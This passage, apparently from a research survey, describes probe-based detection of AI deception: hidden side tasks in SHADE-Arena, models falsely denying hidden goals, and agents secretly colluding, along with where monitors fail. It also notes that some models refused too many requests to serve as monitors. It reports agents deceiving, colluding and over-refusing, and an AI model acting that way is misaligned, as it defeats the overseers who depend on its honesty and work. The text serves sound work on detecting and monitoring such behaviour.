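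On SHADE-Arena, where some agents have instructions to pursue a hidden side task, the probe's AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The comparison leaves out some leading models, which blocked too many requests to serve as monitors. The gap is small, but the probe is far cheaper to run.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that activations contain information the text doesn't. The researchers compared two models that denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. The transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which model was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. But if 20 of 1,000 denials were lies, a probe with those rates would flag about 19 lies and 29 honest denials.

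In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that activation-based detectors did much worse on lies trained into a model than on lies requested in a prompt. They used 13 models whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed what they denied. Hollinsworth and colleagues report success with hidden goals from that paper, which suggests that better data and larger probes can overcome at least some of the earlier failures.

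Inserted questions might also help detect misleading truths, though Hollinsworth and colleagues did not set out to do this. Researchers could ask the scout that leaves out the flood whether it has omitted anything that would change the traveller's choice, then insert the answer "No", which is false even though the scout's original message was true. This method would be valuable in Among Us, where Milkowski and Weninger found far more equivocation than outright lying, but researchers would need to test it on equivocation.

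These methods require access to the model that wrote the message, which an agent negotiating with another company's agent won't have. *AgentDecept* instead replayed transcripts from Gemini through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. This approach can reveal only what a reader could infer from the text. Replaying two identical denials would produce identical activations, even if only one of them was a lie.

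### Several agents at once

When agents work together to deceive someone, the evidence may be spread among them. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose and colleagues (2026) apply a probe to each agent and combine the scores statistically. They call the method HELIOS and test it on NARCBench, their benchmark for detecting secret collusion in unfamiliar settings.

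Combining scores helps because averages vary less than individual scores. Suppose honest agents' scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and each colluder's score is 1 higher on average. A single colluder is hard to pick out. The average score of three colluders is also 1 higher, but averages of three have a standard deviation of only 0.58, so the group stands out more. However, the monitor has to search for the group. Among ten agents there are 120 possible groups of three, and some honest groups will have high averages by luck, so the statistical method has to allow for the number of groups searched.

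Rose and colleagues trained their probes on agents instructed to collude. The method worked only partly when they tested it in settings where collusion arose without instructions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) identifies a likely reason. In the existing tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. A probe could take the same shortcut in Among Us by recognising a player's role.

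The study therefore adds agents that receive the instruction and refuse it. It also gives agents identical prompts and lets each choose whether to join the collusion. The probes could still identify the agents that joined, even from messages written before those agents said anything suspicious in public. Since the prompts were the same, the probes must have responded to something other than the instruction. A hidden-role benchmark could adopt the same control by letting players choose their side, as *LieCraft* does, and testing whether a probe can identify the defectors before they first lie.
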